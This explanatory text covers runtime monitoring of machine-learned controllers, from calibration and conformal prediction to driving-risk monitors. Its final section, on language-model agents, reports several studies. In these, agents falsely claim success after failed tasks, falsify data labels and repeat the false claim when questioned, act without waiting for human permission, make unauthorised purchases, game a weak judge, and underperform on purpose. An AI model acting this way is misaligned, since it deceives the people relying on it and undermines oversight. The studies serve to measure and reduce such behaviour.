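Conventional equipment has reported its own faults for decades. In a built-in test, a computer runs a calculation with a known answer or checks that the contents of its memory haven't changed, and raises a flag if the check fails. In a self-checking pair, two identical computers run the same program on the same inputs, and a comparator shuts the pair down if their outputs differ.

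These methods work well against random hardware faults. If radiation flips a bit in one computer's memory, it is very unlikely to flip the same bit in the other computer at the same time, so the outputs differ. But if the program contains the wrong formula, both computers produce the same wrong answer and the comparator finds no difference. The built-in test also passes, because the computer is running the program correctly.

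When a trained network gives a wrong answer, the fault is usually more like a wrong formula than a hardware failure. If engineers installed Cofer's morning-trained network on both halves of a self-checking pair, both halves would give the same wrong position in the afternoon, even with working hardware and every weight at its intended value.

Checks for hardware faults are still useful, and a learned component can have one designed for it. *ESupNNet* (2026) describes a second network that reads the main network's raw output scores and detects errors caused by flipped bits in its weights. The paper rates the detector by its $F_2$ score, which combines the share of errors detected, $r$, with the share of alarms that are real, $p$:

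$$F_2 = \frac{5pr}{4p + r}.$$

The score was above 90% on every benchmark. Because the formula gives more weight to detection than to false alarms, a detector that caught 95% of errors could score 90% even if a quarter of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms would probably be much higher in service, where flipped bits are rare.

### Class probabilities

A network that sorts inputs into classes first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

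$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability, is the most common confidence score. Suppose a taxiing network has three output classes, "left of the line", "on the line" and "right of the line", with logits of 5, 2 and 1. Its output is "left" with a confidence of 0.94. Halving all three logits would leave the output unchanged but lower the confidence to 0.74. Training tends to make logits large because, even after the network classifies a training example correctly, increasing the winning logit further reduces the measured error.

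Researchers have known for a decade that the resulting confidence is often too high. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) cites Nguyen and colleagues (2015) for overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs and Guo and colleagues (2017) for temperature scaling, a correction that divides every logit by the same constant. Engineers choose the constant using data the network didn't train on. Halving the logits in the taxiing example is temperature scaling with a constant of 2.

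Uncorrected networks are still overconfident. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested an image classifier with ten classes. On 1,000 images, its average confidence was 98.1%, but it classified only 92.4% correctly. That level of confidence implies about 19 errors, but the classifier made 76.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. For example, the network should be right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 0.9. To measure calibration, engineers group cases with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error. It was about 0.05 for the classifier in *ShiftGuard*.

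A monitor needs errors to get lower confidence scores than correct answers, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. If the classifier had reported 92.4% confidence for all 1,000 images, it would have been perfectly calibrated on them, but the monitor could not have told the 76 errors from the correct answers. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that temperature scaling improves calibration without changing how the score ranks cases. With more than two classes the order can shift a little, but a monitor that rejects the least confident 10% of cases will still reject nearly the same ones with or without the scaling.

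The same paper reports that more elaborate scores rarely detect errors better than the plain softmax probability. In *ShiftGuard*, entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes, ranked the test images in almost the same order as the maximum probability. The paper also measured how far each image's internal features were from the average for the predicted class. Misclassified images were farther away on average, but combining this distance with the confidence scores made error detection worse.

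*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers the explanation that many measures based on internal features reflect how well separated the classes are, which the softmax probability already captures. But the features can also change without affecting that probability. For example, if confidence depended only on the difference between two features, an image with features of 3 and 1 would get the same confidence as one with features of 103 and 101, even if no training image had a feature above 10.

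Shin and Kim's method checks whether the part of the features that the classifier doesn't use is typical of the predicted class. It matched or improved error detection in 382 of 385 comparisons across five networks and many kinds of distribution shift. It helped most on natural shifts, such as photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The count suggests that the extra check rarely worsens detection, but doesn't show what share of errors a monitor would catch.

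### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

Disagreement between several networks is another signal. Engineers train perhaps five networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights, and run all five on every input. For a steering controller, they can measure the spread of the five commands. For a classifier with $M$ members, a common measure is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

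where $p_m$ is the output of member $m$, $\bar p$ is the average output and $H$ is the entropy.

$I$ separates two reasons for doubt. If two networks both give "left" and "right" a probability of 50%, both outputs indicate an ambiguous image, and $I$ is zero. If one gives "left" 99% and the other gives "right" 99%, the average is again 50% each, but $I$ is 0.64. The networks were trained on the same data but give opposite answers, so the data probably didn't cover this case well. Researchers call uncertainty from ambiguous input aleatoric and uncertainty from limited training epistemic.

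*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes ensembles as one of the strongest methods for both calibrating confidence and detecting unfamiliar inputs. It cites a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, in which ensembles consistently did best under distribution shift. The main drawback of ensembles is that five networks take five times as much computation as one.

The members also share their training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time, but they doubt that learned sensors would be independent. The sensors might make different mistakes in rain, which a vote could correct. But if the training data didn't include a certain kind of object, all five might miss it. If that happened in 5% of cases, the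 majority would be wrong at least 5% of the time.

Bayesian methods start from the idea that many different settings of the weights fit the training data. Instead of choosing one setting, they average the predictions of all of them according to how well each fits the data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network. In 2021 Bloomfield and colleagues considered Bayesian methods too computationally demanding for all but the smallest models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reviews substitutes that need less computation, including ensembles, ensemble approximations, and methods that change only the last layer or need only one run of the network. Monte Carlo dropout, another substitute, runs a single network many times, switching off different random neurons each time. If the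 answers vary a lot, the uncertainty is high. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* reports that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty and that researchers now generally prefer ensembles or a Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights, and applying it only to the last layer takes very little computation.

Dropout can even be misleading. *SECURE-AI* (2026) applied it to a network that detects coughs in sound recordings, with 20 runs per recording. The uncertainty was 21% lower for wrong answers than for right ones. On one data set, keeping only the least uncertain half of the predictions cut accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, so a monitor using this signal would have rejected many correct answers and accepted the errors. Switching off neurons didn't change the network's wrong answers, so the 20 runs gave consistent results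 and the uncertainty was low.

### Learned confidence

A network can also learn to output a confidence value $c$ between 0 and 1 alongside its prediction $P$. Bloomfield and colleagues describe one way to train it. The correct answer $T$ is available during training, so the training program can score the network on an adjusted prediction:

$$cP + (1 - c)T.$$

The program scores the network's own prediction when $c = 1$ and the correct answer when $c = 0$, so at $c = 0$ the network isn't penalized for a bad prediction. The network therefore benefits from reporting low confidence on cases it gets wrong. To stop it from reporting low confidence on everything, the program adds a penalty that grows as $c$ falls, multiplied by a weight $k$.

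The effect of $k$ is easiest to see with standard logarithmic penalties. If the network gives the correct class a probability $P$, its total loss is

$$-\ln\bigl(1 - c(1 - P)\bigr) - k \ln c.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero shows that the loss is lowest when

$$c = \frac{k}{(1 + k)(1 - P)},$$

or when $c = 1$ if the formula gives more than 1. When $P$ is 0.5, the best value of $c$ is 0.18 with $k = 0.1$ and 0.67 with $k = 0.5$. The prediction is equally good in both cases, but one network would report nearly four times as much confidence as the other. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues warn that $c$ is not a probability and that engineers can't compare the values from two different networks.

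In operation there is no $T$, so the network has to estimate from the input alone whether the case resembles ones it got wrong in training, and it may never have trained on anything similar. In the experiments that Bloomfield and colleagues cite, low values of $c$ were nevertheless an effective sign of unfamiliar inputs. The best threshold for detecting misclassified inputs was also close to the best one for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so engineers may not need a large collection of unfamiliar examples to choose the threshold.

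The training program in those experiments adjusted $k$ to keep the total penalty close to a fixed budget, which prevented $c$ from settling at 0 or 1 for every input. Bloomfield and colleagues find the budget hard to justify. If the classes are very easy to tell apart, confidence ought to be high for nearly every case, but the budget forces the network to output lower confidence anyway.

### Choosing a threshold

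Bloomfield and colleagues describe two measures of how a confidence threshold trades undetected errors against rejected correct answers. The remaining error rate is the share of all cases in which the network is wrong with confidence above the threshold. The remaining accuracy rate is the share in which it is right with confidence above the threshold. In every other case, the monitor triggers the fallback. A monitor that rejected everything would have a remaining error rate of zero, but the controller would never be in use.

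In an older experiment on German traffic signs, some methods kept the remaining accuracy rate above 80% with a remaining error rate below 0.1%. For 10,000 signs, the monitor would accept more than 8,000 correct answers and fewer than 10 wrong ones, and might reject nearly 2,000. Slowing the car down for every rejected sign would irritate passengers. Ensembles and learned confidence gave the best results but needed different thresholds, for example about 0.9 for an ensemble and 0.7 for learned confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend writing safety requirements in terms of the two rates and choosing a new threshold each time engineers retrain the network.

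Thresholds have a different effect in object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and give the box a confidence score. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a detector to find the runway in images taken during landing. They discarded every box with a confidence below 0.695, the value that gave the best balance between false and missed detections. If the real runway scores 0.6, such a detector reports no runway, and raising the threshold would make these omissions more common. An object that the detector never finds has no box and therefore no score, so a monitor that checks only the scores of reported boxes can't detect the omission.

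Dario and colleagues count an image as a failure if the detector misses the runway or reports one in the wrong place. They measure how many failed images a monitor rejects and how many good images it rejects by mistake. In their classification, a monitor that uses the network's outputs or internal features should always be judged by whether it catches errors. An abnormal output or feature value could mean either that the input is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one.

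A detector's score can be ambiguous. In YOLO, a widely used detector, the score combines the probability that the box contains an object with how closely the box fits it. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a score of 50% could mean a 50% chance that an object is in exactly that place, or that an object is definitely present but its box is badly placed. A car might need to respond differently to these two cases.

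### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns almost any score into a range or set of answers with a guaranteed error rate. For a taxiing network that estimates the distance from the centreline, engineers could aim for an error rate of 1% as follows:

1. Set aside 999 images with known positions that the network didn't train on.
2. Run the network on each image and record its error in metres.
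3. Sort the errors and take the 990th smallest as the threshold $q$.
4. In operation, replace each estimate with the range from $q$ below it to $q$ above it.

If $q$ is 0.8 metres and the network estimates that the aircraft is 1.2 metres left of the line, the range runs from 0.4 to 2 metres left. The monitor can then allow only commands that are safe for every position in the range.

The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the 999 calibration images, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new image's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the 10 largest, so the range misses the true position at most 1% of the time. For $n$ calibration cases and a target error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the error with rank $(n + 1)(1 - \alpha)$, rounded up.

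The network doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, because a bad network's large errors make the range wide. For a classifier, the error score can be 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct class, and the result is the set of classes whose scores are low enough. As Bloomfield and colleagues note, the set may contain every class or none, and an empty set can be a sign of an unfamiliar input.

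Researchers have applied the method to aircraft. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses it on a simulated taxiing system whose network outputs probabilities for different positions and headings. The study sets aside 15% of the data for calibration. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) enlarges the box around a detected runway, by a fixed margin or in proportion to its size, so that the box covers the true runway at a rate the user chooses.

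An error rate of 1% is still high for a safety system. At ten estimates a second, it means an average of 360 wrong ranges an hour. The rate is also an average over all cases. If 5% of the operating time is foggy, the range could be wrong 0.1% of the time in clear weather and 18% of the time in fog, and the average would still be about 1%. Error rates can also differ widely between kinds of object. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* recognised 97.1% of the cars but only 83.7% of the cats.

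The guarantee doesn't apply separately to the cases the monitor accepts, either. Suppose the ranges are wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, and the monitor accepts only the 200 cases with the narrowest ranges. All 10 errors could be among those 200, giving an error rate of 5% when the controller is in charge.

Distribution shift is a bigger problem. If all the calibration images came from the morning, afternoon images aren't exchangeable with them, and the afternoon error rate could be far above 1%. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* mentions an extension by Gibbs and Candès (2021) that adapts to changes over time by adjusting a working target after every case. With a long-run target of 1% and a step size of 0.01, an error lowers the working target by 0.0099, which widens the next range. A correct range raises it by 0.0001, so it takes 99 correct ranges to offset one error.

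The extension controls only the long-run average, so errors can still cluster just after conditions change. It also needs to be given the correct answer after each estimate. GPS might provide this for a taxiing aircraft, but a car that misclassifies a pedestrian usually receives no correction.

### Tests on cars and robots

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison for vehicles in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They tested several signals on recorded drives, using neural networks that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. They counted a plan as a collision if it brought the car within a metre of another road user, which happened in about 8% of plans.

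Five of the signals tested on a planner called UniAD were:

- **Dropout:** the spread of the planned end points when parts of the planner are switched off at random.
- **Geometric rule:** whether the plan overlaps the paths that the planner predicts for other road users.
- **Ensemble:** a vote by five versions of the planner, each using the geometric rule.
- **RiskMonitor-T:** a small network trained to predict collisions from the planner's internal representations of its plan and of other road users.
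- **RiskMonitor-G:** the same kind of network, with the predicted paths of other road users as additional inputs.

The false-alarm rates below follow from the published precision of each signal and the share of plans that led to a collision.

| Signal | Safe plans flagged when it catches 50% of collisions | Safe plans flagged when it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 30% | 50% |
| Geometric rule | 3.2% | 26% |
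| Ensemble | 3.1% | 11% |
| RiskMonitor-T | 8.7% | 20% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 2.6% | 10% |

Random flagging would flag 50% of the safe plans to catch half the collisions, so all five signals contain some information, though dropout contains the least. The ensemble did well on UniAD, but on another planner, VAD, it had to flag 15% of the safe plans to catch half the collisions. The vote was the best of four ways Xiong and colleagues tried to use the ensemble, so the result doesn't show that simple disagreement works as well.

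Even the best signal raises far too many alarms for a monitor that stops the car. Alves and colleagues wanted no more than one false alarm a year. At one check a second, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% would produce an average of 94 an hour, although many would probably come in bursts.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common danger is. When RiskMonitor-G caught half the collisions, 63% of its alarms were real in the recorded drives, compared with 95% in a simulator of dangerous scenarios, where about half the plans led to a collision. The monitor was hardly any better at recognising safe plans in the simulator, where it wrongly flagged about 2.7% of them. If only 1 plan in 10,000 were dangerous, the same false-alarm rate would produce more than 500 false alarms for every collision it caught.

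In the simulator, making the car brake to a standstill when the risk score was high reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G and to 26.5% with RiskMonitor-T. This is a large improvement in scenarios designed to cause crashes, though the test covered only 14 scenes.

Fallbacks that are too cautious can cancel the monitor's benefit in ordinary driving. *Centaur* (2025) tested a signal that caught 41.3% of a planner's failures and classified 68.3% of all cases correctly. If a tenth of the cases were failures, the signal wrongly flagged about 29% of the good ones. Switching to the fallback lowered the overall driving score with every signal tested, and signals that identified more failures lowered it further.

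A high uncertainty score can also reflect a difficult situation that the controller is handling well. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 most uncertain moments of a simulated car. Collisions occurred in 7 of them and other unsafe behaviour in 9 more. Most involved other road users, often while the car was changing lanes or crossing a junction, and 17 had no visible cause. The study looked only at moments of high uncertainty, so it does not estimate how many collisions happened when uncertainty was low.

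Tests on unfamiliar inputs tend to be small. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a robot arm on putting a black cup in a box, when the familiar cup was green. The arm succeeded 30 times and failed 20 times. The paper's failure-detection signal had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, which is the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes it didn't flag. For example, it would score 82.5% by detecting 17 of the 20 failures and wrongly flagging 6 of the 30 successes. The result is promising, but each failure changes the detection rate by 5 percentage points, and a different cup colour is a mild change.

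The best signal also depends on how the robot fails. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combined two signals. One worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. The other tended to detect more failures when the robot kept retrying the same action or fell back on a default movement that didn't suit the situation. Each signal did well on some tasks, but only the combination was reliable across all of them.

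### The independence objection

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that confidence computed as part of a prediction is unlikely to be diverse enough to serve as a monitor on its own. The same fault can affect both the answer and the score, just as one cause disabled both controller and monitor in the earlier calculation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that engineers can't use a network's output scores as they are to detect failures, because the network can be wrong with high confidence.

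The cough detector is a clear example of the problem because its errors were stable, which made its uncertainty low. Shin and Kim's explanation of the blind spot in softmax confidence is similar. If the classifier does not use an unusual feature when choosing an answer, a score calculated from the same outputs usually will not reflect that feature either.

However, a score can share many of the controller's components and still be informative. RiskMonitor-T used only the planner's internal representations, and it caught half of UniAD's collisions while flagging 8.7% of the safe plans. Those representations therefore contained information that some of the selected plans were dangerous. Such a monitor would probably do worse if the planner failed to detect a cyclist, because the representations might then contain no information about the cyclist.

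Independence isn't enough either, as the falling coverage of Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor showed. The objection is still a good reason to expect a self-report to miss many of the controller's failures until engineers have measured its miss rate.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that confidence scores can still contribute to a safety case alongside other guards. A score's value as a second line of defence depends on how many of the errors missed by the other guards it catches, so its detection rate over all errors is a poor measure of that value. Suppose a separate guard misses 10 of every 100 dangerous commands. If the confidence score catches 5 of those 10, the two together miss only 5. If it instead catches 50 of the 100 but only 1 of the 10 that the guard misses, the two together still miss 9.

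When engineers combine a confidence score with another guard, a low score can trigger the fallback early, but a high score should never overrule that guard. The design in *RADICS* (Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, 2021) follows this rule. One monitor tracks the system's state and always switches to a safe controller near failure, as in Simplex. A second monitor estimates the learned controller's confidence and brings the switch forward if it is low. High confidence lets the learned controller continue only until the state monitor takes over. Wheatman and colleagues state that the confidence monitor isn't enough by itself to keep the system safe.

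Wheatman and colleagues tested the design on simulated traffic lights. During a change in traffic that the learned controller handled badly, cars averaged 3.4 metres per second with no monitor, 4.7 with the state monitor and 5.1 with both monitors. In this test, the second monitor simulated the next 100 seconds of traffic and predicted the average speed. It didn't use the controller's confidence, so the experiment supports early warnings in general rather than self-reports. Wheatman and colleagues also limit the design to systems in which no single decision can cause total failure, which they say probably rules out self-driving cars.

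A self-report can be useful without another guard's reliability depending on it, but it can also supply information that the guard needs. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network that locates several points on a runway and states its uncertainty about each one. They adapted a method that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals. In its general form, the method finds the aircraft position that best fits all the points, measures the distance $r_i$ by which each point misses that fit, and rejects the result if

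$$\sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

is too large, where $\sigma_i$ is the stated uncertainty. A point that is 3 pixels off adds 36 to the sum if the network claimed an uncertainty of half a pixel, but only 1 if it claimed 3 pixels.

This check can catch a confident error, because a point that is badly wrong usually doesn't fit with the others. It depends on accurate values of $\sigma_i$, because it will accept bad points if the network overstates its uncertainty. It also can't detect an error that moves all the points consistently, as might happen if the network located the wrong runway.

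The measured miss rate must be based on enough real failures. To be 95% confident that a self-report misses no more than 10% of a controller's errors, engineers would need to observe at least 29 independent errors, all of them flagged by the self-report. If it missed one, they would need at least 46. They would also need separate evidence for fog, darkness and any other condition in which the miss rate might differ.

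## Language models that report their own mistakes

Engineers can use a large language model as a controller by having software carry out the text it generates. The text might be an instruction to a robot or a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a program that changes flight bookings. Developers call a model used this way an agent.

The outputs of such a controller are much harder to model than a steering angle, which a monitor can compare with a range. A call to a booking system is a piece of text, and whether it is right depends on what the customer asked for, what the airline allows and what is already in the database. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers can't completely specify or analyse the behaviour of systems built on these models by studying the model alone. They also expect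 formal verification to run into severe problems of scale and specification.

A language model can describe its own errors in words. Before it acts, it can report how likely it is to be right, or request help or permission from a person. Afterwards, it can report any rules it broke or shortcuts it took. Zheng and colleagues want the learned parts of a vehicle or robot to report "unknown" or a degraded status whenever their uncertainty is too high or the conditions they rely on no longer hold.

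A report can miss an error because the model doesn't recognise it, or because the model recognises it and doesn't report it. Here, recognising an error means only that the model has the information it would need to report it. If a share $u$ of errors goes unrecognised, and a share $r$ of the recognised ones goes unreported, the reports miss

$$u + (1 - u)\,r$$

of all errors. With $u$ = 30% and $r$ = 20%, they miss 44%. Perfect honesty would lower this to 30%, and perfect recognition would lower it to 20%.

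### Stated probabilities

A stated probability, such as "I am 90% sure", is part of the text a model generates. It doesn't have to match the model's softmax probabilities, which apply to the next fragment of text. A model can word the same answer in many ways, so a low probability for one wording may not mean the answer is doubtful.

Whether the stated number is any use depends on how training scored it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "unsure". Guessing can never lose points, so training on such scores favours confident guesses. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) mentions data sets with this flaw. If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right gains from answering only when

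$$p - k(1 - p) > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{k}{1 + k}.$$

With $k$ = 9, it should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Training can also score the stated probability $c$ directly. A standard penalty is $(1 - c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. On average this comes to

$$p(1 - c)^2 + (1 - p)c^2 = (c - p)^2 + p(1 - p),$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. The best strategy is to state the true probability.

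Better calibration helps with unrecognised errors because it doesn't require the model to identify which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 commands a 90% probability of being correct. About 100 will be wrong, and a monitor that requires 95% will stop all 1,000, including about 900 correct ones. Calibration helps much less with recognised errors. A model that has faked a test result already has the information to put its probability of success near zero, and whether it reports that probability depends on what training rewarded.

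According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview answered "unsure" to 55.2% of factual questions in several languages and gave a wrong answer to 12.1%, the lowest error rate of the models compared. The summary calls this well calibrated. But if all its other answers were right, the model was wrong on 27% of the questions it didn't answer with "unsure". The figures also don't show how many of the "unsure" questions it would have answered correctly, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

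### Asking before acting

An agent that asks for help is useful only if it asks at the right moments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the company's newest model and its relatives, includes an experiment on this. Agents worked in simulated office applications for email, sales and similar jobs. Their instructions were deliberately ambiguous, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases. In some runs, the agents also received a confirmation policy listing the actions that require a person's approval.

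| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without → with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

The policy cut the older model Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths. Sol could evidently recognise a purchase but often didn't treat it as something that needed approval. The policy helped less with data disclosure, and not at all for Astra. This may be because an agent can tell that it is about to buy something more easily than it can tell whether a document is confidential. These figures cover only harmful outcomes, so they don't show how often the agents asked for approval they didn't need.

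A model that asks for permission may also act without waiting for the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated security exercises, and according to the card, the model tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases. In 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which its written reasoning sometimes identified as automated. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the exercise was a simulation, so the institute is unsure how far the result applies to real systems. A request for permission protects the plant only if separate software holds the action until a person replies.

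### Claims of success after a failure

Agents often report that they have completed a task when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs in which eight models handled simulated requests from customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A program judged each run by comparing the final state of the system with the state the task required, so nothing the agent wrote could affect the verdict.

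The agents failed 1,730 times. In 36% of those failures, the agent claimed success in its last message, for example by confirming a refund that never went through. In another 44%, it admitted the failure or passed the case to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani classified the messages by searching for set phrases, a method that agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200. Advani classified only the failed runs, so the study doesn't measure how often agents admitted to failures that hadn't happened.

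The models falsely claimed success in between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in these runs it tended to argue that an action should have worked without checking whether it had. It seems more likely that the model didn't recognise its errors than that it noticed them and didn't report them.

The share varied by setting, from just under half for the airline and the retailer to 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could also check the result. Only one of the three settings allowed this, so Advani treats the effect of an outside check as a hypothesis.

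Advani also studied four older models that used email, shopping and other applications and then recorded "success" or "fail" in a database. With two of the four agent designs in the data, the models recorded success in 76% of their failures. With the other two, they recorded success every time they finished, so their reports gave no information about whether they had succeeded.

Missing information explains many false reports. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents report a tool's failure honestly when they are told about it, and make up values mainly when they have to infer it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) found a similar weakness in chatbots that received requests they couldn't carry out, such as setting a reminder. The chatbots had no tools, and their instructions didn't mention this. Four models made empty promises or false claims in 35.5% to 59.7% of their replies.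 In another condition, models claimed in 10.4% of replies to have saved a user's preference when they had never called the tool that saves it.

Engineers can prevent some of these errors by making every tool return a clear message when it fails, but agents can still misreport a failure they have been told about. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models records of failed actions, such as a crashed test program, and collected 3,600 responses across 100 tasks. A fixed rubric for human raters defined a false success as a claim that the unavailable action had worked. Responses written under a structured reporting policy contained far fewer false successes, and most were still useful. The policy told the models how to report, so missing information can't have caused all the false claims.

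OpenAI's system card measures disclosure in a very simple case. The model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, the failure rate was 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The tool was unavailable in every run, so no admission could be false.

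Sol's failure rate was 10 times Astra's in the card's original text and almost 50 times Astra's in the later figures, after OpenAI had slightly updated the test. Both models' rates may therefore depend heavily on details of the test. On coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, such as false claims to have verified something, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra.

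The same card describes a case in which the model had the information but sometimes didn't report it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did in 36 of 100. When testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction. Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model, both for this reason and because it had only three days for testing.

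### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to admit its errors. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. They used each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They followed each answer with a question about whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

Li and colleagues then tested the model on four long tasks unrelated to school questions. In half of the runs, the instructions included a second, undesirable objective and told the model to keep it confidential. When asked directly afterwards, the original model never admitted to having such an objective. The fine-tuned model did so almost every time, with an $F_1$ score of 0.98 and false admissions in 0% to 1% of the runs without a hidden objective. $F_1$ gives equal weight to the share of objectives detected and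 the share of admissions that are true. These figures imply that the fine-tuned model concealed roughly 3% to 4% of the objectives.

The hidden objective was part of the model's input, so the model had everything it needed to recognise it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can lower $r$, but it provides no evidence about $u$. The fine-tuning did not significantly change how often the model achieved the hidden objective. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about objectives, partly because some of the objectives, such as always booking an expensive airline, weren't obviously harmful.

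OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate confession after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

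That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI charts false confessions for each set of tests but gives no average.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. In terms of the formula, $r$ was close to zero in these tests, and most of the remaining misses came from $u$, which more honesty training would do little to reduce.

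*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a slightly improved version of this training. A separate model classified the confessions, using a definition of the bad behaviour in each test. When the tested model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly correct even before training. Training made it more likely to admit that it had broken an instruction, instead of expressing doubt, when it had misbehaved.

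Results got worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to underperform on purpose. Most of the failures there were borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. A monitor could still use such an admission to trigger the fallback, but engineers who read it might look for the wrong cause.

### Why a separate reward might favour honesty

Suppose that cheating on a task earns a reward $R$, that admitting it forfeits this reward, and that a judge pays $C$ for a confession it accepts. The judge accepts an honest admission with probability $a$ and a false denial with probability $b$. An admission then earns $aC$ on average and a denial earns $bC + R$, so honesty pays only if

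$$(a - b)\,C > R.$$

If the confession has its own reward, the model keeps $R$ whatever it confesses, and honesty pays whenever $a > b$.

Barak and colleagues use the example of a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so training favours cheating. A false denial might fool the confession judge half the time. An honest confession still earns more reward than a false denial if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, and they expect that it will. A model that cheated can show how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

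One of OpenAI's experiments supports this. A model was trained to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and a weaker model that counted badly judged the results. The model learned to satisfy the judge without getting the counts right, so its measured accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but those became more accurate, until the model was admitting nearly 100% of its violations.

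However, a wrong word count is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, and the condition $a > b$ may not hold for subtler faults. Suppose the judge would notice an unmentioned fault only 2% of the time, so $b$ is 0.98. If the fault is complicated, the judge might misunderstand and reject 10% of honest explanations, so $a$ is 0.9. Training would then favour silence. Developers could counter this by giving the judge more computing time or by rewarding the model more for admitting serious faults, but they would need to know that $a$ exceeds $b$ for the faults that matter most in their system.

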